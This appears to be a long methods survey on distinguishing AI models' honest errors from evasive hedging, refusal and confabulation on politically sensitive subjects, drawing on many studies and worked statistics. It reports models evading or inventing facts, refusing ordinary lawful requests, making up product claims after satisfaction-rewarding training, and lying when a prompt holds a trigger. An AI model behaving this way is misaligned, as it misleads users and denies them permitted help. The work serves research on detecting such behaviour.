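Suppose a model can correctly answer 100 sensitive questions and 100 neutral ones, but hedges on 45 of the sensitive questions and 10 of the neutral ones. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 46 if the questions are independent. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the model can answer all 200 questions. A third group of questions that the model can't answer shows whether it hedges more when it lacks the answer.

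The two groups of questions could still differ in hedging for innocent reasons. A model may give one fact in all ten samples and another in only eight, which is a reason to hedge the second, so the groups should match in reliability as well as difficulty. Some sensitive facts are also disputed. Historians disagree about the number of deaths at Tiananmen, so a careful answer hedges it. The date of the crackdown or the charge against Liu Xiaobo makes a better test. Refusals can also hide evasive hedging, because a model that refuses the questions it would otherwise hedge gives fewer hedged answers. The investigator should therefore report the results for every code in both groups.

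Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related test in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*. They asked seven models 23 questions about basic human rights, such as whether people from a given country should have the right to return to it, and varied only the group named, using 205 national and ethnic identities. They counted an answer as hedged if it brought in an opposing view, even a minimised or implied one. They did not count answers that raised an opposing view only to refute it, or that described how well a country protects the right in practice. One model affirmed one group's right to return outright, but its answer about another group included a section headed "Arguments Against".

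Hedging varied significantly by group in four of the seven models. The evidence was very strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups. It was much weaker for GPT-4.1 and two Claude models, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.036 from a chi-square test that is unreliable when most groups have no hedged answers. Adding "given their history" to the question increased hedging in every model.

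These questions are about what should be the case, so there is no fact for the model to know. Javed and colleagues treat the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the right answer for every group. Readers who accept that standard can call the extra hedging unwarranted, but the hedging doesn't show that a model withheld information. The same limit applies to *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), in which the researchers expected direct answers to questions about universal rights. Claude answered 68.8% of those questions by presenting several viewpoints and avoided another 16.7%.

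In *Clash of Languages* (2026), 11 models hedged the "con" side of 14 political topics more than the "pro" side, by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The gap was in the same direction in all 16 languages. Hedging evidently depends on which position a model is presenting, but this may be because the evidence for some positions is weaker. Only a comparison on known facts would rule out that explanation.

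### How well hedges track ignorance

Models don't reliably hedge when they are guessing, so a confident falsehood isn't a sign that something other than ignorance caused it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models and coded the unprompted hedges in their answers. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge (60.8% to 82.5% across the models). The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

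Sadi and colleagues used three levels of certainty and found that hedging detected errors with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The score is low because wrong answers were hedged only somewhat more often than correct ones. A detector that only records whether an answer contains a hedge has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between those two hedging rates, or about 0.57 here.

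They also removed the key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification, or declined, about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed whom the question meant, and they hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for the full questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

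An unhedged falsehood about Tiananmen is therefore not evidence of evasion, because models state most of their ordinary errors just as plainly. Heavy hedging on facts a model knows is better evidence, because models hedge few of the answers they get right. The 11.1% figure is only a rough benchmark, because Sadi and colleagues did not test which correct answers the models knew and which they guessed.

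Training can also teach a model to hedge in ways unrelated to its uncertainty. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In one case, a customer wanted a television with HDR, but the product data lacked this information for all three models. Before the training, the assistant said it had no information. Afterwards, it made up a claim but worded it cautiously, saying that two of the models "are likely to have HDR capability".

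Across cases where the data were silent about a feature, Llama-3-8B's claims that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues compared p, the probability the model gave a statement when asked separately, with y, whether it asserted the statement to the customer:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 0 means that a model's assertions closely follow its beliefs or systematically reverse them, and an index near 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. A question about televisions isn't politically sensitive but can still carry commercial pressure, so a neutral control question has to be free of both.

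The same work separates weasel words from *paltering*, which means misleading people with selected truths and corresponds to the code for omitted facts. Of the four habits the researchers measured, paltering did the most damage to customers' choices after training, while weasel words had no detectable effect. A coder who looks only for vague wording would therefore miss the more harmful habit.

On political opinion questions, weasel words were the most common of the four in all five models tested. They appeared in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. Some vagueness is reasonable here, because these questions often have no agreed answer.

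### Detecting vagueness automatically

Word lists are the easiest way to find hedges. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, had nine models defend their verdicts on moral dilemmas and counted four kinds of hedging words in 6,778 scored defences. Poorly supported defences contained about 13 words such as "might" and "perhaps" per 1,000, compared with 9 in the others. About 97% of all defences contained at least one, so the presence of one did little to identify the poorly supported defences.

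Word counts could not separate warranted hedging from evasive hedging. The researchers also searched for open concessions such as "you're right", but 96.7% of the defences had none. They concluded that the distinction remains "unresolved at the lexical level". Moral dilemmas make the problem harder because nobody can say what the model should have been sure of. On factual questions, the knowledge test helps separate the two kinds of hedging by checking whether the model knew the answer.

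Classifiers trained on political interviews also misclassify hedged replies. Syed and Pedersen's system labeled direct but tentative replies, such as "I believe we will consider raising funds", as ambivalent. It also labeled ambivalent replies as clear when they combined a concrete claim with qualifications. Confusion between clear and ambivalent replies caused 36 of the system's 55 errors on the final test, but the system never mistook a clear non-reply for a clear reply.

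Their system scored 0.76 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each category equal weight. The best of the 40 teams reached 0.89. On the nine finer types, a larger version of their model scored only 0.28, which suggests using a few broad codes, at least when software does the coding. A classifier trained on presidents also learns from speakers for whom unclear answers are normal, since politicians give clear replies to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews.

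Judge models can read a whole answer in context, but they also make many mistakes. Srivastav and colleagues instructed two small models to produce ten kinds of manipulative answer, including strategically vague ones, and tested whether judges could spot them. Given a definition of the kind to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers on average and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Without the definition, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%, and the reasoning model o3 missed 52%. If only one answer in 100 were manipulative, about 92% of GPT-4.1's flags would be false alarms even with the definition. The labels record only whether the researchers induced the vagueness, so a good score would not show that a judge can recognise a justified hedge.

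Speakers of different languages differ in how much doubt they think a hedge expresses. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI sounded in answers with various hedges. Japanese readers rated the most confident expressions lower than readers of the other languages did, and Italian and Hindi readers rated the least confident ones higher. A difference in hedging rates between Chinese and English answers may therefore partly reflect the languages themselves. Hedging rates for sensitive and neutral questions are comparable only if the questions are in the same language.

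### How far people and judge models agree

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one code is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Liang and colleagues found that their judge matched the majority of human raters on weasel words in 83.3% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.21. Rates like the following would produce that result. If the judge and the human majority each apply the label to 88% of answers, they will agree by chance 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time, and

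κ = (0.833 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.21

High agreement between judges can also mislead when a code is rare. Javed and colleagues' two judge models agreed on hedging roughly 97% of the time or more, but most answers contained none, and two judges that never reported a hedge would have agreed every time.

Human coders find evasion the hardest category. When a second person coded Frank's 128 Chinese-language answers, kappa was 1.0 for refusal, 0.79 for propaganda, 0.68 for accuracy and 0.54 for wrong facts, but only 0.40 for evasion, which researchers conventionally call fair. On a different set of 96 answers, from an experiment that altered the models' activations, kappa for evasion was 0.93. That set defined evasion more narrowly, as an answer that acknowledges the subject but redirects. People can evidently code evasion consistently when the definition is tight and the cases are clear.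 Liang and colleagues had ten untrained people rate each answer using a short definition, and the raters agreed on weasel words hardly more than chance would predict.

Judge models label more answers evasive than people do. Of the 96 answers, Frank's human coder labeled 16% evasive, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 45%. Gemini flagged 43 answers, and the human agreed on 14 of them. The human had coded about half of the other 29 as partly factual, and most of the rest as generic filler or accurate. Gemini mistook incomplete answers for evasive ones. The judges and the human agreed almost perfectly on answers about Tiananmen but often disagreed on answers about Uyghurs.

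These figures are enough to work out a correction. The human coded 15 answers as evasive and 81 as not evasive, so Gemini's hit rate was 14/15, or 93%, and its false-positive rate was 29/81, or 36%. For a new batch of similar answers,

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

If Gemini flags half of the new batch, the estimate is (0.50 − 0.36) / (0.93 − 0.36), or about 25%. This estimate is rough because the hit rate comes from only 15 evasive answers, and a serious calibration would need many more.

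The investigator has to calibrate the judge separately on sensitive and neutral answers. A judge that wrongly flags 36% of non-evasive answers about politics but 5% of those about football would create a 31-point difference even if the model never evaded. Hiding the subject helps when the answer still makes sense without it. Javed and colleagues removed group names before two people rated 40 answers from each model, then wrote a judge prompt that matched those ratings more than 90% of the time. It is safer to write the prompt using one set of human-rated answers and measure its errors on another, because a prompt fitted to particular answers will make fewer errors on them than on new ones.

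Human coders should also finish their coding before they see the judge's labels. When Liang and colleagues showed raters the judge's reasoning, the raters agreed with its verdicts on weasel words 90% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that seeing the verdicts probably influenced the raters. Calibration should be repeated whenever the judge changes. Frank found that some models refuse to classify answers about Chinese politics, and that this can change between generations of a company's models.

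Sadi and colleagues' two raters reached a kappa of only 0.498 on hedging at first, but agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and coding the answers again. High agreement can still hide a shared mistake. The raters had a kappa of 0.853 on correctness, but both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the rules said to count them as abstentions. They made this mistake on all 19 such replies that both had scored. The researchers found it only by checking the labels against the written rules, and they had to recode 247 answers.

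## Comparing answers across topics, wordings and languages

Once the answers are coded, the pattern across them can suggest a cause. Honest errors should become more common as questions get harder and as the training text covers a subject less, while deflection should become more common as the subject gets more sensitive, even when the facts are well known. An investigator can test this by changing one feature of a question at a time, such as its subject, tone, country or language.

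Two false biographies show why investigators need to compare a model's answers across topics. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures. Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, described one of them, Dmitry Pavlov, as a professional boxer. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese model called him a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. The first answer looks like a mix-up over a common name. The second looks like evasion, but Pan and Xu point out that thin training data can also produce completely wrong answers. An investigator could ask the second model about Tawakkol Karman, the Yemeni activist who won the Nobel Peace Prize a year after Liu. If the model describes Karman correctly, ignorance is a less likely explanation for its answer about Liu.

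Noels and colleagues excluded the 8.8% of answers that described the wrong person, because they thought a developer was unlikely to deliberately make a model hallucinate. This would also remove any evasive confabulation from their results.

### Building matched controls

Frank wrote 32 sensitive questions on eight Chinese political topics and gave each one a counterpart of the same form. Questions about Tiananmen have counterparts about Kent State, where US National Guard soldiers killed four students in 1970. Questions about Xinjiang have counterparts about the internment of Japanese Americans, and those about Tibet have counterparts about Western Sahara. Since both questions in each pair concern state violence or disputed territory, a model that avoids such subjects in general should avoid both.

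Tiananmen and Tibet are better known than their controls, Kent State and Western Sahara. In English, this makes the test stricter, because ignorance should cause more errors on the controls than on the sensitive questions. In Chinese it may not, because censors have removed much of the discussion of Tiananmen from Chinese websites.

Controls also need checking before use. Frank put all 64 questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, which answered every one neutrally. Frank also excluded three sensitive questions from the comparison because they were confounded. A model can treat even a harmless-looking subject as sensitive. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

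### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model gets 24 of 32 sensitive questions wrong and 4 of 32 controls. The gap is 75% − 12.5% = 62.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25/32 + 0.125 × 0.875/32) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 44 to 81 points. With only eight questions of each kind, 6 wrong answers on one kind and 1 on the other give the same gap, but the interval runs from about 25 to 100 points. The smaller test is still some evidence of a difference, but it gives little indication of its size.

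Both intervals assume the answers are independent. Frank's 32 questions cover only eight topics, and a model that deflects one question about Tiananmen will probably deflect the next. If answers within a topic have a correlation of 0.5, the 32 questions carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the first interval widens to about 33 to 92.

Frank saw how misleading small tests can be when screening 46 models from 28 developers. The screen measured how much more often each model censored the Chinese questions than their counterparts. With eight questions of each kind, many models seemed to discriminate strongly. With 32, most of those effects disappeared:

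| Model | Gap with 8 questions | Gap with 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | −50 points | +74 points |

Frank attributes the early results to noise, since a single question moves an eight-question score by 12.5 points. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest changes. If a model censored 9% of sensitive questions and no controls, a test of eight randomly chosen questions would show an 88-point gap less than once in a million tries. The first eight questions may have been unrepresentative, or the models' online services may have behaved differently the second time.

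In the larger screen, only four of the 38 models with usable results had gaps above 20 points. ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B each had a gap of 74 points, Amazon's Nova had 38 and a model from the Chinese company Meituan had 21. Another 29 models were within 10 points of zero, including all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Frank tested. Chinese origin by itself is therefore a poor predictor of a large gap, although three of the four largest gaps were in Chinese models.

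### Separating the topic from the tone

A model may refuse a question because of its subject or its hostile wording. Frank's questions come in four tones: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" is neutral, while a provocative question might call Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. If a model refuses even the neutral version, the topic is the cause. If it refuses only the harsh versions, the cause could be ordinary safety training against inflammatory content.

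Frank reports that Chinese models refused some neutral factual questions, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only harshly worded ones. The evidence about Phi-4 is weak. In Frank's comparison of languages, Phi-4 refused no English questions, and all the Chinese-language questions were accusatory or provocative, so any question it refused had to be harsh. A proper test would ask for the same fact in all four tones in each language.

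Smaller changes in wording may also affect answers. Pan and Xu suggest that a model might answer differently if a question calls Ai Weiwei a pro-democracy activist rather than an artist. They used the same wording for every model, so their results cannot show how much such labels change the answers.

### Swapping the country

Changing only the country in a request gives a closer match than finding a similar historical event. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

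| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the refusals, because the task is the same and the models usually helped even when the town was fictional and they could have no knowledge of it.

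The swap changes the danger to the user as well as the political sensitivity. Organising a petition is more dangerous in China than in Canada, so a model might refuse in order to protect the user. That could be why the US models also refused more often when the setting was China. Danger to the user is a less convincing explanation for refusals to help the government's supporters. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in favour of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support for it. They also refused 41.7% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone.

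The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) makes a wider comparison. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models, eight of them American, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places that tolerate political criticism and 34% of requests about places that punish it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws did not apply.

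Taiwan allows criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% of requests about the other four permissive places. Local speech law cannot explain that difference. Taiwan's connection to China might, but the Board did not test why the models refused.

These experiments are good evidence that models treat some countries as more sensitive than others. But a model that declines to write a flyer has not given a false answer, so an investigator looking for evasive confabulation would have to swap the countries in factual questions and record which answers contain invented content.

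### Changing the language

Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused 18.8% of the questions, and the refusals concerned Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. It evidently had the facts in English, but a full test would also check whether it has them in Chinese.

That percentage is only three refusals in 16 questions, and another count in the same work gives four. The 16 English questions in the same two harsh tones produced none. If language made no difference, three refusals would all fall in the same language one time in four. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Zhipu's earlier GLM-4 also refused 18.8% of the Chinese questions and none of the English ones, so the refusals do not distinguish GLM-Z1 from Phi-4.

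GLM-Z1's other Chinese answers averaged 3.75 out of 5 on Frank's slant scale, compared with 1.83 for Phi-4 and a nearly neutral 1.08 for GLM-4. GLM-Z1 and GLM-4 share an architecture but differ in post-training, so post-training is a plausible source of the slant.

The language of a request can also change how a model avoids it. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models redirected the user or heavily qualified their help in 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English. The gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 62 points in English but about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than the one in English. The Chinese labels are preliminary and come from two AI reviewers, and AI reviewers tend to over-report evasion.

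Similar overall refusal rates can also hide differences in which topics a model refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025. DeepSeek's refusal rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but the most refused topics differed. In English they included freedom of speech and liberalism, while in Chinese they included suffering under communist rule and the anti-corruption purge.

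### Whether the training text explains the difference

A model may answer differently in Chinese because it learned from different text, even if no one trained it to deflect. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

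They then trained Llama-2-13b on more of this material. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Nothing in the experiment rewarded it for avoiding a subject, so a slanted answer in Chinese may be a false account it learned, or just a learned preference.

Commercial models show the same pattern. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to favour governments more when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. These comparisons included American models, so a difference between languages is not specific evidence of Chinese censorship.

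Similar answers in two languages are not evidence of neutrality either, because both can be biased. *Model Audit*, a companion to that research, compares nine recent models' answers in English and Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China differ only slightly between the two languages because its English answers are already strongly favourable. In English, it describes the country's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

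Using controls in both languages removes part of the problem:

language-specific gap = (sensitive − control error rate in Chinese) − (sensitive − control error rate in English)

Suppose a model gets 60% of sensitive questions and 25% of controls wrong in Chinese, and 20% and 15% wrong in English. The gap between sensitive questions and controls is 35 points in Chinese and 5 in English, so the language-specific gap is 30 points. Subtracting the controls largely cancels out a general weakness in Chinese, which would raise both Chinese error rates, but not missing information about censored subjects, which affects only the sensitive questions. Pan and Xu note that censorship has left Chinese training text with little about protests and other collective action, so the most sensitive subjects are often the ones with the least Chinese text for a model to learn from.

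### Comparing models from different countries

Pan and Xu asked each of their 145 questions in up to 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but these differences were much smaller than those between models from China and the others. Chinese-language training text therefore cannot explain the whole gap in refusals.

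Their results on false answers are less clear. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's rates were around 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the other models. The automatic scoring agreed with human judgments only 83% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. Wrong answers included those that disputed the question, left out the main facts or invented false ones, and only the invented facts could be evasive confabulation.

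The 30 less sensitive questions are a useful control. Pan and Xu chose them by judgment and checked the topics on Baidu's censored search engine. The gap between the two groups shrank on these questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not avoiding Chinese politics altogether. The topics may still differ in difficulty, since training text probably covers top leaders better than it covers dissidents.

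More recent models vary widely. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts supporting 50 harmless political claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. They counted a model as complying if its post kept or strengthened the claim's force.

| Model | Harmless claims | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
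| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

The two sets of claims are not closely matched. One harmless claim is that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, while one critical claim is that China has subjected Uyghurs to mass detention. Some of the drop may come from the critical claims being more controversial. The OpenAI models drop by 12 to 18 points, which gives a rough idea of how large that effect could be. DeepSeek V4 Flash drops by 78 points, but GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, drops by only 7. Equally severe criticism of other governments would make a better control.

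Russian and American models also have sensitive subjects. Noels and colleagues found that YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat refused especially often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. Asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT directed the user to search results. *Longitudinal Monitoring* reports that, among US political figures, GPT-4.1 most often refused questions about Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. These results describe models from 2024 and 2025. A refusal about a politician may reflect a policy of neutrality.

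### Ruling out general caution

A high refusal rate on Chinese subjects does not by itself show that China is the reason, because a cautious model may avoid politics everywhere. Claude Opus 5 declined or weakened 30% of the harmless claims in InfoOps Bench but only 17% of the China-critical ones. These rates fit broad caution and show no extra avoidance of criticism of China.

Differences between countries can also depend on the type of request. In the Oversight Board's test, the models refused 41% of requests for political opinions whether or not the country restricted speech. When users asked for critical material, the refusal rate depended on the country. An investigator who tested only requests for opinions would have seen refusals but missed the difference between countries.

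Comparing groups of models is a weaker way to rule out caution as an explanation than the country swap, which compares each model with itself. Liu and colleagues compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the 18.4 points to −0.9.

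### Finding filters outside the model

A provider can also block an answer with separate filtering software, in which case the refusal is little evidence of what the model has learned. Noels and colleagues look for error messages and for identical stock replies to different questions as signs of this. They found error messages from DeepSeek and Gemini, and stock replies from GigaChat, YandexGPT and occasionally Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Some of the Russian pattern may therefore come from filters.

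Kimi K3 complied less often with China-critical prompts than with harmless claims, and its provider's filter can explain only part of the gap. In Quelle and colleagues' test, the provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, and they counted the blocks as refusals. The model complied with 24% of the 200, or about 48 prompts. If it had also complied with all 55 blocked prompts, its rate would have been about 52%, still some 36 points below its rate on harmless claims.

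Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by the provider as refusals, so their 86.1% may include the effects of filters as well as the models' own behaviour. The Oversight Board switched off the filters offered by the cloud services it used. Running a downloadable model on one's own computer is a stronger test, because it also removes any hidden instructions the provider adds to the conversation. If a model run this way still calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, the false biography comes from the model itself.

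## Asking again and asking the model about its answer

If a model still calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist when no outside filter is involved, an investigator can repeat the question to see whether the model gives the same answer. They can also ask the model whether its answer was true. Both tests take little effort and need no access to the model's internals, but honest errors and evasions can produce the same results.

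### Semantic entropy

Repeating a question measures a model's *self-consistency*, or how far its samples agree. Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compares meanings instead. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

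semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose a model gives four different birthdays for the same person in ten samples, split 3, 3, 2 and 2. The entropy is

−(2 × 0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.37 nats

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. If it gives one date nine times and another once, the entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats

Ten identical answers score 0, and ten different ones score ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the score by this maximum, so the two earlier examples score 0.59 and 0.14.

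Scattered answers suggest ignorance because a model with no information about a birthday gives many dates similar probabilities, so random sampling produces different ones. A false answer that keeps coming back suggests that something in training favours it, perhaps a common misconception, an official account or a reply that raters rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for arbitrary errors. They say it doesn't cover misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies told in pursuit of a reward.

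Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the wording. These figures don't measure how well semantic entropy separates ignorance from deflection, which is what an investigator who already knows that an answer is false needs to do.

### Stable errors that are still honest

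A model can repeat a false answer without evading anything. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors on trivia and science questions where 15 random samples all agreed with the model's most probable answer. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the samples varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 when they all agreed. This follows almost by definition, since an answer that never changes has zero entropy whether it is right or wrong.

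Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer scattered errors but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. A bigger share of a large model's honest errors will therefore look like something it learned. Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes the stable errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

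Asking other models the same question can help here. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error, so most of these errors were evidently specific to one model. If several models from one country repeat the same false account of a protest and models from elsewhere do not, a chance error is unlikely. The account could still come from shared training text rather than from training to deflect.

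Long answers produce another kind of confident hallucination. A model's earlier words become part of its input as it writes, so one invented detail can lead to others that fit it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers against the web and compared the first false claim in each run of consecutive false claims with the later ones. In four Qwen3 models, the later claims were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A false claim also made another more likely, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest.

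If a model's biography of Liu starts by wrongly calling him a scientist, the model may then confidently invent a university and a research field for him. Its confidence shows only that these details fit the first mistake. An investigator should break the biography into separate claims and ask about each in a fresh conversation, where the earlier inventions can't influence the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar method on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question and measured how well these agreed with the original claim.

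### Deflection that varies

Deflection can also produce scattered answers. Casademunt and colleagues published several of Qwen3-32B's answers about how Liu's relatives and associates fared after his Nobel Prize. One answer was that the government had placed no special restrictions on them. Another was that Liu had broken Chinese law and that the user should consult official channels. Neither answer implies the other, so they would count as disagreement under semantic entropy even though both avoid the facts.

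Suppose a censored model gives an approved account five times out of ten, refuses three times and tells the truth twice. Its semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the example of a model that names Toronto, Montreal or Vancouver as the capital of Canada. If that model gave these answers five, three and two times out of ten, its semantic entropy would be the same. An investigator can tell the two cases apart only by reading the groups of answers, which show that the censored model sometimes tells the truth and otherwise avoids it, while the other model names only wrong cities.

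The grouping of answers can also mislead. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others. The software treated these as different answers and flagged a confabulation. Answers about a sensitive event often differ in how much they leave out, so the same problem could make a model that omits facts look ignorant.

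Ten samples may also be too few to catch a rare truthful answer. If each answer has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being truthful, the chance that none of ten samples is truthful is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 45 samples, that falls to about 10%.

### Asking how confident the model is

An investigator can also ask a model how confident it is, rather than infer this from repeated answers. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate each answer for *belief*, or how likely it was to be correct, and *commitment*, or how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. When the researchers told three open-weight models to answer falsely, the models' average belief in their deceptive answers was 0.05 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. Telling Qwen3-32B to express maximum certainty raised its commitment on one set of questions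 from 0.44 to 0.85, but its belief stayed below 0.1. A model's willingness to defend an answer is therefore poor evidence that it rates the answer as true.

Low belief also helped identify deception that nobody had requested. In scenarios that pressured a model to mislead, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Asad and colleagues also report scores of up to 0.99, but those were calculated on a mix of answers given under honest and dishonest instructions, so they may partly reflect which instruction the model received.

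These scores come from separating deceptive answers from all others, most of which were presumably correct, so they do not show that belief ratings separate evasion from honest error. A well-calibrated model that guesses a stranger's birthday should also report low belief in its answer. The rating is more useful after a knowledge test, because if the model reliably gives the true answer elsewhere, ignorance is less likely to explain its low belief in a false one.

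A high belief rating doesn't rule out deflection either. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. One Gemma model and one Qwen model gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues say that the models behave as though they believe these answers. But the models usually answered correctly without the trigger, so the false answers had not replaced the true ones. A sensitive subject could work like such a trigger, so that a model rates an approved account as true but gives a different one when the question changes.

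### Unrelated questions as a lie test

A model asked directly whether it lied may repeat the lie. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions without being told to. So they asked about other things instead. After a suspect answer, they put 48 fixed yes-or-no questions to the model, resetting the conversation each time so that one reply could not influence the next. Some were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" Others were ordinary factual questions or near-nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green if the morning breeze is purple.

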